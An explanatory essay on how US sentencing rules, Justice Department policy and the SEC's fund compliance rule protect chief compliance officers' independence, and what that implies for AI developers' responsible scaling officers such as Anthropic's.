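# Chief compliance officer independence as a precedent for AI responsible scaling officers

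## What compliance officers and responsible scaling officers do

A chief compliance officer (CCO) runs a company's program to prevent and detect breaches of law and company rules. The post is common in US business, and regulators in some industries require it. The responsible scaling officer (RSO) is much newer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, created the post in 2023 for the staff member responsible for implementing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Some other AI developers have given similar work to people with other titles. Here, "AI safety officer" means any named person whose job is to see that an AI developer follows its safety policy.

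Chief compliance officers (CCOs) and responsible scaling officers may both have to oppose the executives who run their company. US lawmakers, regulators and courts have had decades to think about what happens to CCOs in that position, and they have written rules meant to stop executives from ignoring, underfunding or firing them. AI developers have had about three years to think about the same problem for responsible scaling officers. How much the experience with CCOs can guide them depends partly on how similar the two jobs are.

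### Boards, executives and control functions

Shareholders own a company but leave the running of it to others. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive officer (CEO), approves the biggest decisions and can replace the CEO. The executives are the CEO and the other senior managers, who run the business from day to day, and some of them usually sit on the board too. An independent director has no job at the company and no material financial tie to its management, and so can vote against the CEO without putting a salary at risk. (US sentencing rules use a broader term, "governing authority", for a board or whatever other body stands at the top of an organization.)

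Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the directors. That majority is four of seven seats, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes for the other three. Dario Amodei, the CEO, is a director, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board. A responsible scaling officer who took a dispute to this board would bring it before two of the company's top executives, along with a majority whom outside trustees can replace.

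Most large companies also have control functions, such as compliance, risk management and internal audit, which are departments that check the work of those that make and sell things. A board has good reason to pay for them because it meets only occasionally and gets most of its information from the executives it supervises. Those executives often gain from a deal or launch within the year, through bonuses and promotions, while the harm from a broken rule can surface much later and fall on shareholders, customers or strangers. Control functions also help an honest CEO, who can't personally watch ten thousand employees.

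### Where the two posts came from

The modern compliance officer owes much to a scandal in military purchasing. In the early 1980s defense contractors vastly overcharged the Pentagon, and President Reagan set up the Packard Commission to investigate. The commission recommended in 1986 that contractors adopt ethics programs, and contractors founded the voluntary Defense Industry Initiative that year, according to ECI (2021), an association for ethics and compliance staff. GovCWiki's *Compliance Programs* puts the number of founding companies at 32. The idea reached other industries through the organizational Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges have used since November 1991 to set fines for convicted companies. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, trace how the US Sentencing Commission developed them. The Commission's first draft weighed setting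 fines by the company's blame or by the harm done and the odds of getting caught. After several rounds of hearings, it settled on an economic incentive, under which a company that had policed itself effectively could get a smaller fine. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which exposed CEOs and finance chiefs to personal liability and directed the Commission to review its guidelines. In 2004 the Commission strengthened its criteria for a compliance program and defined more precisely what a board must oversee. ACC Docket's *Whose Risk is it Anyway?* argues that the collapse in share prices made a deeper impression on companies than the penalties did.

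Some regulators went on to require a CCO explicitly. For example, according to James Fanto's *The Governing Authority's Responsibilities* (2018), the Securities and Exchange Commission required registered investment advisers to have one starting in 2004, and the inspector general of the federal health department directed hospitals to put one in charge of their compliance programs.

No regulator asked for the responsible scaling officer (RSO). Anthropic credited the idea of a responsible scaling policy to ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In the first version of its policy, dated September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind. The RSO is the seventh of eight procedural commitments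 in the policy. The three-sentence entry makes a "designated member of staff" responsible for the proper execution of the commitments. That person must report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) every quarter, including on any deficiencies, and sooner after a substantial failure. The entry doesn't cover who appoints the officer, sets the officer's pay or can dismiss the officer. The early officers also held other senior jobs. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reports that in October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer.

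### The CCO's neighbors

Outsiders easily confuse the CCO's work with that of three other people in a large company. One is the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, who advises on what the law allows and defends the company against lawsuits. The CCO has to find out whether people in the company are following the law and make it more likely that they do. The two usually agree, but José Tabuena describes a case in which they don't. A health care company wants to sign a contract with a group of physicians, and the CCO believes it may break the law. The general counsel sides with the executives, who think the deal is sound. Both concede that it is a very close call. The CCO must then decide whether to take the matter to the board even though the general counsel disagrees.

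That step is much harder if the CCO works under the general counsel. *The Chief Compliance Officer*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, draws on interviews with 70 general counsels and CCOs and reports that many public companies have therefore moved compliance out of the legal department. In an essay on the site of Harvard's Belfer Center, Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, instead favored placing the CCO under the general counsel and the finance chief, with the CCO dealing mainly with the process of compliance. He preferred this to having the CCO report to the CEO and the board, or making one person both CCO and general counsel, because he thought a company's most vital need was a strong general counsel with a broad remit.

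Internal auditors review records after the fact to check whether the company's controls worked, including the compliance department's. The chief risk officer (CRO), usually found at a bank, measures and limits the risks that business units take. Most of those risks are legal, such as lending too much to one borrower. In *The Compliance Function within an Enterprise Risk Management Framework*, Ortwine calls compliance "first among equals" of a company's risk functions, including the CRO's, but leaves internal audit out of the ranking. He is a bank's general counsel, and a CRO might rank them differently.

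The RSO's job combines compliance and risk management. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer receives reports of noncompliance, as a CCO would, but also approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of risk assessments, which is closer to a chief risk officer's work. A CCO can often ask whether a rule forbids something, but an RSO may have to judge how much danger is acceptable when nobody can measure it well. Experience with risk officers at banks is therefore relevant to the RSO too.

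### Five features of independence

"Independent" is a loose word for an employee. An officer can be well protected in one respect and exposed in another, so it is more useful to look at five features separately:

1. Appointment and removal. Who chooses the officer, and who can dismiss the officer? Removal protection is a rule that an officer can be dismissed only with the consent of someone other than the executives being watched.
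2. Pay. Who sets the salary and bonus, and what does the bonus depend on?
3. Reporting line and access. The reporting line is the relation that settles who supervises the officer, sets the officer's pay and judges the officer's work. Direct access is the right to speak to the board without going through executives. An officer can have direct access while reporting to an executive.
4. Authority. What can the officer stop, and who can overrule the officer?
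5. Resources and information. Does the officer have the staff and money to investigate, and does bad news reach the officer in time?

Suppose an AI developer has promised its customers a new model on the first of the month. Ten days before the release, testers find that in 3 of 40 attempts the model gave correct help with a hard step in making a dangerous virus. The safety officer wants four more weeks to improve the safeguards, but the CEO wants to release on time and improve them afterwards.

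The dispute arose only because the officer heard about the result. Had the testers reported to the head of product, she might have been told that those 3 attempts were a minor issue, or heard about them only after the launch. To learn how serious they are, she needs more tests, which take staff and computing time that the head of product would rather spend on the release. If the tests confirm the finding and company policy requires her signature, the company can't release the model until she signs. If she can only advise, the CEO can hear her out and release it anyway, leaving her only the option of going to the board. If she has direct access to the board, she can call an independent director that evening; otherwise the board may hear only the CEO's account, or nothing. She also knows that if her bonus depends on the year's revenue, the delay she is asking for will cost her money. And even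 a required signature is not much of an obstacle if the CEO can dismiss her and quickly find a replacement who will sign.

The features depend on each other, so a strong one can be worth very little if another is weak. For example, an adviser whom the CEO cannot fire may restrain the CEO more than an officer who has a veto but no protection from removal.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) starts from a similar launch dispute and argues for a condition outside the officer's post, which is that the company must be able to afford the delay. It proposes that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch, to find out whether using the safeguard would set off a financial crisis. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause in training.

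### Whose rules the officer enforces

The largest difference between the two posts is that a CCO mostly enforces outside law, while an AI safety officer mostly enforces a policy that the company wrote and can change. A bank's CEO cannot repeal inconvenient money-laundering rules, and the bank's CCO can point out that a regulator may fine the bank and a prosecutor may charge the people responsible. An RSO who says that a release would breach the RSP is appealing to what Anthropic calls "our voluntary framework". The CEO and the RSO propose changes to it, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. A CEO who is losing an argument under the policy can therefore try to amend it, but cannot do so alone.

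Anthropic amends its responsible scaling policy often. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026 and still current on the company's policy page in December, is the ninth version in under three years. The Sentencing Commission, by comparison, comprehensively amended its organizational guidelines only twice in their first twenty years, according to Jackson and Grilli's *“Carrot and Stick” Philosophy*, and no company can amend those guidelines. The science is young and a policy fixed in 2023 would have aged badly, so frequent revision isn't damning in itself. Many of the changes were clarifications, and some tightened oversight. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the LTBT the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, in which the company periodically assesses its models' risks and justifies continuing.

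The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that a developer that paused alone would only let less careful rivals set the pace. Williams and Freund largely accept that reasoning and note that an escape clause had already made the commitment conditional, but they still think the change makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. An RSO who wants to halt a release can no longer cite the general promise to pause that was in force in 2025, only narrower text, such as a commitment to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors.

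The difference is one of degree. CCOs also enforce codes of conduct that their companies wrote, and some AI safety policies are beginning to acquire legal weight. Williams and Freund note that such company frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Compliance programs developed in a similar way. The defense contractors' programs of 1986 were also voluntary, and five years later the Sentencing Guidelines gave companies in general a financial reason to have a compliance program.

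## Compliance officer independence in US sentencing and prosecution policy

The federal government gives companies two incentives to have a compliance program. The Sentencing Guidelines offer smaller fines to companies that have one, and the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to consider the program when they decide whether to charge a company. Both the Sentencing Commission and the department have had to work out what makes a program "effective", including how much independence the officer in charge needs.

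### What counts as an effective program

The definition is in section 8B2.1 of the Guidelines, part of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). Most of its seven elements concern matters such as written standards, training, discipline and confidential reporting. The element that bears on independence, §8B2.1(b)(2), gives duties to people at three levels of the company.

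The board must know what the program contains and how it works, and exercise reasonable oversight of it. At least one senior person must have overall responsibility for the program. Directors, executive officers, heads of major units such as sales or finance, and large shareholders count as senior. At least one named person must run the program from day to day and report periodically to senior managers and, "as appropriate", to the board or one of its committees. The company must give that person "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access" to the board or the committee.

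One person can fill both of the last two roles. If the general counsel has overall responsibility and a CCO runs the program under them, the CCO should typically brief the board at least once a year. The Commission thus did not take a side on whether compliance belongs in the legal department.

Of the five features of independence, §8B2.1(b)(2) covers resources, authority and access to the board. It leaves out who appoints and supervises the officer, who can dismiss them and who sets their pay. It also describes the features it covers with vague adjectives. For example, it does not define "appropriate authority", so a company could argue that an officer who only gives advice has enough of it.

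The Commission had a practical reason to be vague, because the same text applies to multinational banks, labor unions and family firms. In a small organization, the board may run the program itself, and managers can monitor compliance by walking around and watching. The standard can also rise without an amendment, because failing to follow "applicable industry practice" counts against a company's program. If most large banks began letting their CCOs meet directors alone, a bank that refused would find it harder to argue that its program was effective.

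The Commission defines a compliance program as one designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct, so the scheme would not cover an AI developer's breach of its own safety policy unless the breach also violated a criminal law.

### The program credit and its exceptions

A judge who fines a company under the Guidelines starts from a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offense levels, the company's gain from the crime, or the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then raises or lowers the base fine by a multiplier that depends on the company's culpability score. The score starts at 5. It rises if managers were involved, if the company had a record of similar misconduct, if it violated a court order or if it obstructed the investigation. It falls by up to 5 points if the company reported itself, cooperated and accepted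 responsibility.

Under §8C2.5(f), a company's culpability score falls by 3 points if the crime occurred even though the company had an effective compliance program. The crime itself doesn't prove that the program was ineffective, because otherwise no convicted company could get the reduction.

A company loses the credit if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it. As a rule, it also loses the credit if a senior person took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. Willful ignorance means failing to investigate when a reasonable person would have. The same rule applies to senior managers of any unit with 200 or more employees and to people who run the compliance program. If the person involved is a less senior manager with substantial authority, or if the whole organization has fewer than 200 employees, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective,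 but the company can try to prove otherwise.

It is natural to doubt a program that the company's own leaders ignored. But a flat rule of this kind gives a company little reason to protect its CCO from the CEO, since the credit disappears in exactly the cases where the CCO most needs protecting. The Commission softened the rule for small organizations in 2004. In 2010 it created an exception for organizations of every size, after a consultation that, according to Grilli and colleagues, drew more public comment than any other proposed amendment that year. Under §8C2.5(f)(3)(C), a company whose senior people were involved can still have the credit if it meets four conditions:

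1. The people who run the program have "direct reporting obligations" to the board or to a board committee, such as the audit committee.
2. The program detected the offense before anyone outside the company did, or before outsiders were reasonably likely to.
3. The company promptly reported the offense to the authorities.
4. Nobody who runs the program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it.

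Under the Commission's commentary, an officer has "direct reporting obligations" if they have express authority to communicate personally with the board or committee, promptly on any actual or potential crime and at least once a year on how the program is working. This requires direct access to the board or committee but not a reporting line, so a CCO can satisfy the condition even if the CEO is their boss and sets their bonus.

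The words "express" and "personally" still exclude some arrangements. A CCO who relies on the general counsel to pass a memo to the directors doesn't qualify, and neither does one who could probably get a meeting with them but has never been told so. The weakness is that the CEO could dismiss the CCO a month after a meeting with the directors and the company would still meet all four conditions.

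### A worked example

Suppose a company has 6,000 employees and its head of sales took part in a large fraud. The base fine is $100 million. Because a senior person was involved and the company has at least 5,000 employees, the judge adds 5 points to the starting score of 5. The company's later conduct then matters a great deal:

| What earns credit | Culpability score | Multipliers | Fine range |
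|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2.0 to 4.0 | $200–400 million |
| Self-reporting, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $100–200 million |
| All of that plus an effective program | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $40–80 million |

The program credit lowers the bottom of the fine range by $60 million and the top by $120 million. If the company had met every other condition but never given its CCO the express right to speak to the board, it would lose the credit and return to the middle row.

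These scores and multipliers match the 2025 manual. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective November 1, 2026, raised the base fines in the table by 18% to 50%. For offenses committed on or after that date, the offense level that previously carried a base fine of $100 million carries $150 million, and the program credit at that level would be worth between $90 million and $180 million.

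The example is far from typical, however. Grilli and colleagues put the average fine over thirty years at more than $9 million but the median at $100,000.

### How rarely companies earn the credit

Grilli and colleagues found that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 received the program credit. The fine guidelines don't cover environmental crimes and several other kinds of offense, so it is fairer to count only the 2,421 organizations to which courts applied them, but even then the rate is about 0.5%.

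The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations* records no compliance program credits for fiscal 2024. The Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* records one among 36 organizations for fiscal 2025, and none of the 36 received the five-point credit for self-reporting.

The 2010 exception seems to have been used even less. One of its four conditions is that the organization promptly report the offense, and none of the 11 organizations in the thirty-year review had reported theirs to the authorities. In the exception's first decade, it seems that no sentenced company kept its credit through its CCO's direct access to the board.

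About 10% of sentenced organizations had some compliance program, but hardly any had one that a court credited. Watnik (2023) cites the low number of credited programs in pointing out that the Guidelines list the elements of an effective program without detailing how to put them into practice. On this reading, companies can't tell clearly what they must do to earn credit.

Two other explanations probably matter more. First, most of the organizations that courts sentence are small. About 70% had fewer than 50 employees, only 6.4% had 1,000 or more, and nearly 90% had no compliance program. Second, the large companies that employ CCOs mostly settle before a judge calculates a fine. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) counted 14 corporations that received leniency deals from the Justice Department in 2023, 10 of which had at least 5,000 employees. The Commission's data leave out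 such deals, and Public Citizen urged the Commission to add them.

A company that met all four conditions of the 2010 exception would have caught the crime first and reported it promptly, so it would also be a strong candidate for such a deal, or for no charges at all. The low count therefore means that a prosecutor usually makes the decision that matters for a large company. It doesn't prove that good programs go unrewarded.

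### The questions prosecutors ask

The Justice Department announced in 1999 that prosecutors would weigh a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it. In 2017 the department published a list of questions for that purpose, which it has revised several times since. The department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), updated that September, directs prosecutors to assess the program both at the time of the offense and at the time of the charging decision, so a company with a poor program can still improve its position after the crime comes to light.

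The questions fall under three headings: whether the program is well designed, whether it has the resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice. The part on "autonomy and resources", under the second heading, is much more detailed than the Guidelines.

Prosecutors ask where the compliance function sits in the company, whom it reports to, and whether the person who runs it also holds other jobs, as Anthropic's first two responsible scaling officers did. They compare compliance with other important functions in rank, pay, resources and access to decision-makers. They also ask about turnover among compliance staff, so a company that has had four CCOs in five years will have to explain why, even if its reporting structure is sound.

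Prosecutors ask whether compliance has a direct reporting line to any directors, how often they meet, and whether senior managers attend. The last question deals with a problem that the Guidelines do not cover, which is that a CCO with an express right to address the board may be reluctant to use it in front of the CEO.

Prosecutors also ask who decides the pay, promotion and discipline of compliance staff, which would include dismissal. They ask whether the company has refused requests for money or staff, and why, and whether compliance staff can access the data they need to monitor transactions. Since the 2024 version, they have also compared the technology a company uses to find business with the technology it uses to detect risks, and a company would do badly if its risk detection were far less advanced.

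Perhaps the most telling question is whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance objected. Most of the other questions are about how compliance is organized, which a company can improve in a few weeks once it learns of an investigation, but it can't cancel a deal it went ahead with three years ago.

None of these questions has a required answer. A company may put its CCO under the general counsel, or let the CEO set the CCO's bonus, as long as it can explain why. The department says it uses no rigid formula, and the guidance leaves prosecutors to judge how much each answer should count. That flexibility suits a wide range of companies, but it means a board can't know in advance whether a given weakness will matter.

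### Certifications and monitors

In 2022 the Justice Department began to require some companies that settled with prosecutors to have both the CEO and the chief compliance officer certify, near the end of the settlement period, that the compliance program was reasonably designed to prevent and detect further violations. One of the first was Glencore, a mining and commodities company that pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation charges that year.

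Kenneth Polite, who ran the department's Criminal Division at the time and had been a CCO at a Fortune 500 company, presented the certifications as a way to strengthen CCOs. The argument is that if the CCO has to sign, the company has to give the CCO enough information and influence to sign honestly. Many compliance officers instead saw a personal legal risk, because a knowingly false certification can be a crime and other people control the compliance program's budget.

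Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on whether the CCO can credibly refuse to certify. The CEO could still dismiss a CCO who refused, but the replacement would face the same legal risk, which ought to make it harder to find someone willing to certify. However, the requirement applies only to companies that have already been caught and have settled, and certification comes at the end of a process that may last three years.

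A compliance monitor is a stronger measure. The monitor is an outsider, paid by the company, who checks the program and reports to prosecutors. A monitor can tell prosecutors that the CCO lacks staff or that executives are ignoring the CCO, and the CEO can't fire the monitor for it.

The Justice Department has largely stopped requiring independent monitors. A May 2025 memorandum by Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, limited monitors to cases where a company "cannot be expected to implement an effective compliance program or prevent recurrence", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. A review on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, found that none of the department's corporate settlements in 2025 imposed a monitor. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*, the department's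 Fraud Section was overseeing the compliance programs of 39 companies under settlements; 33 of them reported on themselves and six had independent monitors.

Monitors are expensive, and some companies don't need one. But when a company reports on its own progress, the government relies more on the honesty of people inside the company, probably including the CCO. If the CCO and the CEO disagree about how the program is going, there is no longer a monitor who could confirm the CCO's account.

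### The 2026 enforcement policy

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice issued its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy, which covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Under the policy, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates with the investigation and promptly fixes the problem, unless there are certain aggravating circumstances.

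The Justice Department's new corporate enforcement policy is novel mainly because it applies across the whole department. Since 2022 the department's divisions and the regional US attorneys had each adopted their own policies, and Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026) notes that the new one displaced a policy that prosecutors in Manhattan had issued weeks earlier. McCarter & English's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes a three-part framework for judging a company's disclosure. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Issues Unified Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) finds that the new policy largely mirrors the one the Criminal Division had updated in May 2025. Under the 2025 version, a company that narrowly failed to qualify for avoiding charges could still get a large cut in its fine and avoid a monitor, while other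 companies received less leniency.

The policy affects compliance officers mostly through timing. A company can volunteer information only if it learns of the crime before the government does, so it has a strong interest in a CCO who hears bad news early and can take it to the directors quickly. The Criminal Division's earlier policy also tied the third step, fixing the problem, to the quality of the compliance program, including the authority and independence of the people who run it.

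The policy helps a CCO less when executives don't want to disclose an offense. Disclosure is voluntary, and a CEO who took part in the offense may gain nothing from it, since the department promises leniency to the company while it pursues the individuals. Such a CEO has a strong reason to keep the matter from the board. Leniency benefits the company's shareholders, but the CCO can help them get it only by bypassing the CEO.

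### Incentives without a required structure

An obvious criticism of these policies is that they require almost nothing. A company that never expects prosecutors to investigate it can ignore them, and one that does can adopt a compliance program mainly for show. Neither the Guidelines nor the prosecutors' questions require board approval to dismiss a CCO, whereas a Securities and Exchange Commission rule does for investment funds.

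Courts can impose more on convicted companies. A judge must put a company on probation if it has at least 50 employees and still has no effective compliance program at sentencing, and can order it to set one up. But these orders affect very few companies. In fiscal 2025, judges ordered programs in 18 of 110 cases, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizations Section*.

Companies adopted the programs anyway. Grilli and colleagues report that the number of organizations with compliance and ethics departments rose sharply right after 1991, and that companies built their programs around the seven elements. The government counted 198,000 compliance officers in 2011 and 291,000 in 2021, although these figures include people who check licenses and permits. The Commission is judging its own work a success, which is a reason for some caution, but the growth is hard to dispute.

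Courts rarely apply the credit, so the threat of a larger fine can't explain all of that growth. The Commission's list spread because other authorities borrowed it, and a company that ignored the Guidelines came to risk trouble with its shareholders, its regulator and the federal government as a customer. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, whose rulings govern many large US companies, held in the *Caremark* case that directors have a good-faith duty to see that their company has adequate information and reporting systems, and said that any rational director would take the Guidelines into account. The federal health department's inspector general modeled its advice to health care companies on the same criteria. A 2007 rule obliged federal contractors to have codes of conduct, and in 2010 the energy regulator copied the Guidelines' system of scores and multipliers for its own penalties.

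So the reply has force, but it mostly concerns whether companies have compliance programs and how many people work in them. Both are easier to count and to grant than independence. A CEO gives up little control by hiring forty compliance staff, but a good deal by letting the board decide whether to fire the chief compliance officer. Companies that copy an official list can be expected to adopt what is on it, and the Commission's list includes direct access to the board but not protection from dismissal.

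## The SEC fund rule and the law on dismissing compliance officers

Since 2004, removing a US mutual fund's CCO has required the consent of the fund's board, a protection that the Sentencing Commission left out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, wrote that rule after a scandal in which executives had overruled their own compliance staff. At most other US companies, a CCO fired by the CEO can only sue afterwards, usually under general whistleblower laws.

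### The trading scandals of 2003

A mutual fund pools the money of many investors and invests it. It typically has a board but no employees. A separate company, the investment adviser, chooses the investments and runs the fund for a fee. The board's job is to check that the adviser treats the fund's shareholders fairly.

Most funds set the price of their shares once a day, at 4 p.m. in New York. In late trading, which is illegal, an investor places an order after that time and still gets that day's price. In market timing, an investor buys and sells fund shares quickly to profit from an out-of-date price. Suppose a fund that holds Japanese shares sets its price at $10.00 based on the last close in Tokyo, but news since then has made its holdings worth $10.20 per fund share. A trader who buys at $10.00 and sells the next day at $10.20 makes 2% at little risk, at the expense of the fund's other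 shareholders.

In September 2003 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, accused the hedge fund Canary Capital of late trading and market timing with the cooperation of well-known fund companies. *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, the release that announced the SEC's new rules that December, reports that compliance staff and portfolio managers at some advisers had pointed out harmful market timing, but executives let it continue because the traders were also customers in other lines of business. The SEC thought that these compliance staff either had no access to the fund's directors or felt unable to approach them after losing the argument with their bosses.

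The SEC had proposed a compliance rule that February, before the scandal broke. The final version added requirements that the board approve the CCO's pay and consent to any dismissal, along with a ban on putting improper pressure on the CCO.

### Rule 38a-1 clause by clause

Rule 38a-1, the fund rule, sets out most of its requirements for the CCO in paragraph (a)(4). Under clause (i), the board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the choice of CCO and the CCO's pay, so directors who work for the adviser can't outvote the independent ones. The SEC counts bonuses as pay and expects directors to check that managers aren't withholding a customary raise or bonus from a CCO who told the board about a failure. Without these protections, an adviser that could not fire its CCO might use pay to pressure the CCO to quit.

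Under clause (ii), the board can remove the CCO at any time with the approval of a majority of the independent directors, and nobody else can do so without the board's approval. The SEC deliberately left the CCO without protection from the board. It reasoned that a CCO who hid a serious failure from the directors would risk losing the job and would probably struggle to get another, because another fund's board would be unlikely to approve them. If one did, SEC staff would examine that fund more closely.

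Clause (iii) requires a written report to the board at least once a year. It must cover how the compliance policies of the fund and its main service providers have worked, any important changes to them, and every "material compliance matter" since the last report. The term means anything the directors would reasonably need to know to oversee compliance. The SEC's proposal had covered only problems that led to corrective action, but the SEC dropped that limit because a fund could have kept a failure out of the report by not correcting it. Serious problems must go to the board promptly, without waiting for the annual report.

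Clause (iv) requires the CCO to meet with the independent directors at least once a year without managers present, though the directors may bring their lawyer. *The Board/CCO Relationship* (2015), by the Mutual Fund Directors Forum, an association of independent fund directors, reports that many boards hold such a session at every regular meeting. That is probably better than the legal minimum, because executives have less reason to wonder what the CCO is telling the directors if the session happens every quarter.

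Paragraph (c) forbids anyone at the fund, its adviser or the firm that sells its shares to "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" the CCO. The SEC took the idea from a similar rule that protects auditors. It had also considered requiring the CCO to be a senior manager, who would be harder to intimidate, but commenters persuaded it that in some organizations it is unclear who counts as one.

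Rule 38a-1 gives the CCO strong protections on removal, pay and access to the board, but no veto and no budget. The SEC wrote in its release that a CCO should have enough seniority and authority to make others follow the policies, but it left this out of the rule. The Sentencing Guidelines, which call for authority and resources, have nearly the opposite pattern.

The protection seems to have cost little. The SEC expected the board's new duties to add little expense, because directors could almost always handle them at meetings they were already holding. FindLaw's copy of the rule, current to January 2025, still has the 2003 requirements for the CCO, but boards have come to rely on the CCO more. In the SEC's *Independent Directors Council* (2018), a letter to an association of fund directors, SEC staff agreed that boards no longer had to determine each quarter whether certain transactions,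 including trades between a fund and its affiliates, had followed the board's procedures, and could instead accept the CCO's written statement that they had. Directors who rely on that statement have more reason to care whether the adviser can punish the CCO.

### A CCO on the adviser's payroll

The largest gap in the fund rule is that the CCO often works for the adviser. The SEC knew that this created a conflict of interest but allowed it because it judged that a well-informed CCO with a conflict would be more useful to the board than an independent one who knew little. Most funds have no employees, so a CCO who worked only for the fund would be outside the company that runs it. That CCO would learn about problems from the adviser's senior managers instead of directly from the trading desk, and executives planning something new would be unlikely to ask an outsider whether it was legal.

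The board therefore controls only part of the CCO's employment. It can refuse to let the adviser take away the title of fund CCO, but the rule doesn't give it control over promotions or any other job the CCO has at the adviser. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum concedes that directors may not in practice have full discretion over pay either. The CCO's salary generally has to fit the adviser's pay scale, because a CCO who earns much more than colleagues will get on badly with them and one who earns less may leave. Some CCOs also hold stock options in the adviser. The Forum notes the risk to their objectivity, but adds that many boards accept such options as an important part of a CCO's pay.

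Boards can choose a different arrangement. The Forum describes CCOs who work only for the fund, CCOs who also serve as the adviser's general counsel or chief risk officer, and CCOs whom the fund hires from an outside firm. It found no arrangement that suits every fund. The most independent CCOs tend to have the least information. Removal protection also depends on the fund having a board. Unit investment trusts are funds without boards, so Rule 38a-1 gives the power over the CCO's removal to the firm that sponsors the trust or sells its units.

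### The Carl Johns case

The SEC brought no case under paragraph (c) for nearly ten years. The first, in August 2013, was against Carl Johns, a portfolio manager at Boulder Investment Advisers in Colorado. The firm's code of ethics required him to get the CCO's approval before making personal trades. According to the SEC (2013), he failed to clear or report about 640 trades between 2006 and 2010, at least 91 of them in securities that the firm's funds held or were buying. He deleted holdings from his brokerage statements before handing them in and forged the CCO's approvals.

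In late 2010 the CCO noticed irregularities and began asking questions. Johns falsely told her that he had closed some accounts, then altered statements he had submitted earlier that were in the paper files. He settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid about $355,000 and accepted an industry bar of at least five years. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues First Order Enforcing Rule Against Misleading Chief Compliance Officers* (2013) concluded that CCOs "should take comfort" in the order.

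They should take only a little. Johns deceived the CCO to hide his own trading, and he left forged documents as evidence. In the scandal that produced the rule, executives knew what their compliance staff thought and overruled them. That kind of coercion may be a single conversation about next year's bonus, and to prove it the CCO has to accuse the people who run the company.

### Advisers' own CCOs and *Sullivan v. Harnisch*

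The same release created Rule 206(4)-7, which requires investment advisers registered with the SEC to adopt compliance policies, review them every year and name a CCO. The rule has no provisions on who may dismiss the CCO, who sets the CCO's pay, or what the CCO must report and to whom. The SEC explained this difference from the fund rule in a footnote, which states that the "governance issues" that arise in funds are absent in advisers. That is, a fund has a board to protect investors from the adviser, and an adviser may have no equivalent. The SEC also expected many small advisers to give the title to an existing employee or an owner.

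Joseph Sullivan's case shows how little the title of chief compliance officer protected him. He held that title at Peconic, a New York hedge fund firm registered as an adviser, where he was also executive vice president, treasurer, secretary and chief operating officer. He said he owned 15% of the firm. According to his complaint, he found that William Harnisch, the CEO and majority owner, had sold stock for himself and his family ahead of sales by the firm's clients. Sullivan confronted Harnisch and insisted that he reverse the trades. Harnisch yelled at him and fired him days later. The two were also fighting over Sullivan's stake in the firm.

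In *Sullivan v Harnisch* (2012), five of the seven judges on the New York Court of Appeals held that Sullivan had no claim for wrongful dismissal, even if his allegations were true. Under New York's rule of employment at will, an employer may fire someone for any reason unless a statute, a contract or the constitution forbids it. The court had made one exception, for a lawyer whose firm fired him because he insisted on reporting a colleague's misconduct. The majority declined to extend it because compliance was only one of Sullivan's five jobs and compliance officers don't belong to a self-regulating profession as lawyers do. They added that Congress could protect CCOs from dismissal if federal securities law needed such protection.

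Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting, wrote that CCOs who wanted to keep their jobs would now learn to "keep their heads down". He also pointed out that, under the argument about the five jobs, a dishonest employer could remove a CCO's protection just by adding titles. His reasoning on that point was stronger than the majority's. The majority's other point, that such protection is a matter for legislatures, is harder to answer, and the New York legislature eventually acted on it.

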